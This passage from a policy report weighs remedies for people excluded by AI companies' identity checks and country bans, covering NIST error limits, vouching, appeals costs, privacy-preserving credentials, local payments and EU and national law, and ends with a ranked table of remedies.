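An organisation can therefore comply without offering any route for a person who has no accepted document, because the procedure it must have for such cases could end in a refusal. It must also have staff who can step in. OpenAI's organisation check would fail that requirement, since OpenAI says its staff can't override a result.

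NIST's guidelines limit disparity in face matching directly. A system may wrongly reject at most one genuine match in 100, and no demographic group's rate may be more than 25% higher than the overall rate. If the overall rate is 0.6%, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%. Many algorithms in NIST's 2019 study would probably have failed this test. NIST also requires one fixed threshold for all groups, so a vendor can comply only by improving its algorithm or loosening the threshold for everyone.

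The limit for document scanners is much looser, allowing them to reject up to one genuine document in ten. A system that only just met both limits would turn away about 11% of honest applicants at the first attempt (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), so the exception procedures matter a great deal.

One more rule would help when a company limits each person to one account by comparing each new face with everyone already enrolled. Under this rule, at most one search in 1,000 may produce a false match, and a person must review a match before the company turns anyone away because of it. With ten million applicants, a system at the limit would still produce 10,000 false matches for staff to review.

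### Other documents and other routes

Some people have official documents, but none that OpenAI and Anthropic accept. The World Bank reports that adult ID coverage is close to universal in most regions and around 80% in sub-Saharan Africa. So outside Africa, accepting more types of document would probably help more people than offering an alternative to those who have no documents.

Accepting combinations of documents is one way to reduce the disparity. For NIST's middle level of assurance, Temoshok and colleagues accept one strong document together with a weaker one, which can be a student or employee card. An AI company could confirm the weaker document by sending a code to the phone number or postal address linked to it. At the lowest level, a single document is enough and face matching is optional. The company could use that level for an ordinary chatbot and the middle level for its most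 dangerous tools.

The non-document route relies on someone vouching for the applicant. That person must pass a check at the same level or higher, and the company records the connection. A company would probably also need to limit how many people each person can vouch for, or one corrupt member could admit many people. Sweden's arrangement is stronger because a government agency does the vouching, but it works only for asylum seekers whom an agency already knows.

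Accepting weaker evidence of identity lets in more impostors. NIST describes how an organisation can compensate with stricter auditing and review of transactions for people who lack the usual documents. Singapore's limited accounts apply the same principle. An AI company could give people with weak documents the ordinary model, with a lower usage limit and closer monitoring, instead of denying them access. Those users would have less privacy, and the company would have to pay for staff and software.

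Accepting more types of document also makes fraud easier. Paper cards are easier to forge than passports with chips, and someone has to know what a genuine version of each additional document looks like. The American proposals on consular cards and taxpayer numbers could instead narrow the range of accepted identification. Identity firms such as Persona serve both financial and AI companies, so a document that banks stop accepting may become harder to use elsewhere.

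### Residence, reasons and a human reviewer

If Anthropic did close accounts because of Russian passports, checking evidence of residence instead would apply its written rules more accurately and sacrifice little protection. Residents could show a permit, a tenancy agreement or a local payslip. They could also confirm the amount of a tiny payment into a local bank account, a method NIST accepts for linking a person to an account, though it doesn't prove residence by itself. Someone in Moscow could borrow an Armenian address, so the company would still have to check where the account is used. This remedy would not work under another order based on nationality, like the one of June 2026.

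Giving people reasons and letting them appeal to a human would help whatever the cause of the mistake. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, the company would need about 110 full-time reviewers. At a hypothetical $80,000 each, they would cost about $9 million a year. Reviewing even ten times as many appeals would cost a fraction of a percent of Anthropic's revenue.

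Companies object that detailed reasons teach misusers how to avoid detection. This is true of the specific signals behind a decision, such as which VPN exposed someone, but not of the general category of reason. If a notice said that a document came from an unsupported country, or that the company believes the user lives in one, an honest user would know what to send next and a spy would learn almost nothing. Appeals written from templates are a bigger problem, and NIST also requires organisations to protect their complaints process from fraud.

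### Proving one fact without showing a passport

A digital credential can confirm that someone is over 18, or lives in a supported country, without revealing a name. In one common design, the issuing authority combines each fact about a person with a random number, turns the result into a short code called a hash, and signs the list of hashes. To prove one fact, the holder reveals only that fact and its random number. The website recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list, and the other facts stay hidden.

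The signed list looks the same at every website, so it can be used to link a person's visits. Issuers can avoid this by giving out a batch of single-use copies. Newer systems use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a valid signature exists without revealing it.

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet with selective disclosure by the end of 2026, so the technology is close to large-scale use. It would protect a Russian exile in Berlin from having their name and face tied to a record of their questions. It would do little to reduce exclusion, since people who can get a European wallet generally have good documents already. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to accept digital IDs, which they now refuse.

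The drawback is that a company could find it harder to recognise a person it has banned. Giving each person a different, fixed pseudonym on each website would largely solve this, because the company could ban the pseudonym without knowing the person's name.

### Payment methods and country rules

Accepting local payment methods would reduce protection against misuse very little. OpenAI already accepts several mobile wallets in Asia, and in most countries a mobile money account is tied to a SIM card that requires ID to buy. An AI company would pay for the connection and some fees, and would gain customers. Payment firms already link foreign sellers to African mobile money, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have to build the link itself.

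Replacing a country ban with limits on dangerous capabilities would affect far more people. A student in Yemen could then use an ordinary model for essays and code, within a modest limit, while the strongest security and biology tools stayed unavailable. FATF's reform moved banks in this direction, and the Dutch scheme is the closest existing example.

The effect of this on misuse would depend on the country. OpenAI serves Yemen, Myanmar and Afghanistan, so most misusers there already have a strong alternative to Claude, and Anthropic's ban adds little protection except on the few tasks that only Claude can do. In China, where the risk of copying is greater, the loss could be substantial even with low limits per person. Propaganda and surveillance software are a problem in every country, because they need only ordinary writing and coding, which a limit on biology and hacking would still allow.

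Sanctions law limits what companies can do without a licence or an exemption. CGAP warns that a bank account with limits so tight that nobody finds it useful counts as access on paper but changes little, and the same applies to access to AI.

Exceptions for researchers, journalists and health workers are a smaller step. FATF's humanitarian exemption of June 2026 is based on the same idea, that a rule against dangerous people should not stop aid. The difficulty is that applicants have to prove they qualify. A journalist in Belarus would have to identify themselves as one, and a leaked list of applicants would be useful to the security services. A press-freedom group or medical charity could vouch for its members, so that the AI company never learned their names. These exceptions would reach thousands of people but leave out everyone else, including students.

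### Local partners for vetted access

Vetting is hardest for organisations in countries whose records an American reviewer can't check. National cybersecurity teams could do part of the vetting. The company would vet each team once, and the team would vouch for the hospitals, banks and power companies it already deals with. The June exemption for Mythos 5 worked in a similar way.

Government teams are not always good partners. Some belong to the state apparatus that spies on journalists, and a government could favour its friends or press the team to divert the tool. In those countries, a university, a regional body or an association such as FIRST might be a safer choice. The company would also need to monitor use and be able to cut off one hospital without cutting off the whole country.

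Funded places would help defenders who qualify but can't pay. Anthropic's $15 million in credits for US state and local governments shows the scale a company can afford, and the same sum would fund 1,500 awards of $10,000 to hospitals and small firms abroad. The companies would bear the cost, and little protection would be lost because each recipient would still be vetted. In security, protection may even improve, since defenders would use the tools to fix flaws. Biology partnerships need more caution, for the reasons that already justify stricter vetting there.

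### Rights that already exist

European data-protection law (the GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, for example because a contract requires one, the person can usually demand a human reviewer, give their side and contest the result. The law covers AI companies that serve people in the EU, whatever those people's nationality. It is uncertain whether losing an account is serious enough to count. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court decided that it was for Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud, and found that the human review was little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who loses access to Claude has a better argument than someone who used it for recipes.

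The same law may apply to detectors. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a European university that fails students because of a detector score, which is another reason to have a real conversation with them first.

The EU's Digital Services Act is probably less useful than it sounds. It requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their terms, and requires online platforms to handle complaints under human supervision. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

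A lesser-known EU regulation on geo-blocking fits the passport complaints better. It bars traders from refusing online services to customers because of their nationality or place of residence within the EU, unless another law requires the refusal. It protects anyone who lives in a member state, including a Russian citizen in Berlin, at least for services sold across a border inside the EU. No court seems to have applied it to an AI company.

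Discrimination law varies more from country to country. In Britain, a neutral rule that puts people of one nationality or ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A second-language student could use this to challenge a badly chosen detector, but would need evidence of a disparity in that particular product. In the United States, a student who sues a university under federal civil-rights law for national-origin discrimination generally has to show that the discrimination was intentional, so unequal error rates alone aren't enough. New Zealand's Human Rights Act counts citizenship as part of national origin and covers the sale of services, so the Russian user there has one of the stronger complaints, if the passport was the reason.

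None of this helps people in an excluded country. A company that doesn't sell in Myanmar owes residents there no reasons and no appeal.

The 2026 proposals most relevant to identity checks concern banks. The AMLA draft would specify what simplified checks in the EU involve and what features an electronic ID must have. The American proposal would let banks ask more questions about immigration status. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful about asking them, because states or a later administration may examine why the banks collected the information and whether it reached immigration authorities. The same advice suits an AI company considering whether to record its users' nationality.

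### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how much burden they remove for each unit of protection lost.

| Rank | Remedy | Burden removed | Protection lost | What the ranking rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local payment methods | Large in poor countries | Almost none | OpenAI already does this in several countries |
| 2 | General reasons and human appeal | Moderate, for every group | Very little | Anthropic's appeal figures and an assumed review time |
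| 3 | Residence instead of passport | Large for emigrants | Little | Anthropic's written rules, but no closure figures |
| 4 | No penalty on a score alone | Large for flagged students | Some cheats go free | University cases and an invented example |
| 5 | Cap set on second-language essays | Large with a poor detector, small with a good one | Some missed cheating | Detector tests |
| 6 | Limited service where a rival already operates | Large | Probably small | Judgement |
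| 7 | Funded places and local partners in security | Small in numbers | Small | Judgement |
| 8 | More documents and people who vouch | Moderate | Some fraud | NIST's rules and Sweden's example, but no fraud figures |
| 9 | Exceptions for certain professions | Small | Small | Judgement |
| 10 | Limited service in China and Russia | Very large | Possibly large | Judgement |

Only the fifth row uses direct measurements for both sides of the ratio, and even there the weight given to a false accusation is a choice. Counting an undetected AI essay as five points of harm instead of one would cut the invented ratio from 15 to about 3, and the cap would still be worthwhile. The last row's rank could change the most. If country rules turn out to stop very little misuse in China and Russia, limited service there would rank near the top, because it would reach more people than all the other remedies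 combined.

Three remedies don't fit the ratio. Publishing error rates wouldn't directly help anyone, but it wouldn't weaken protection either, and it would replace some of the guesses in the table. Digital credentials protect privacy more than access. Supervised assessment strengthens protection against cheating, but it takes staff time and lowers the marks of students who write slowly in English.
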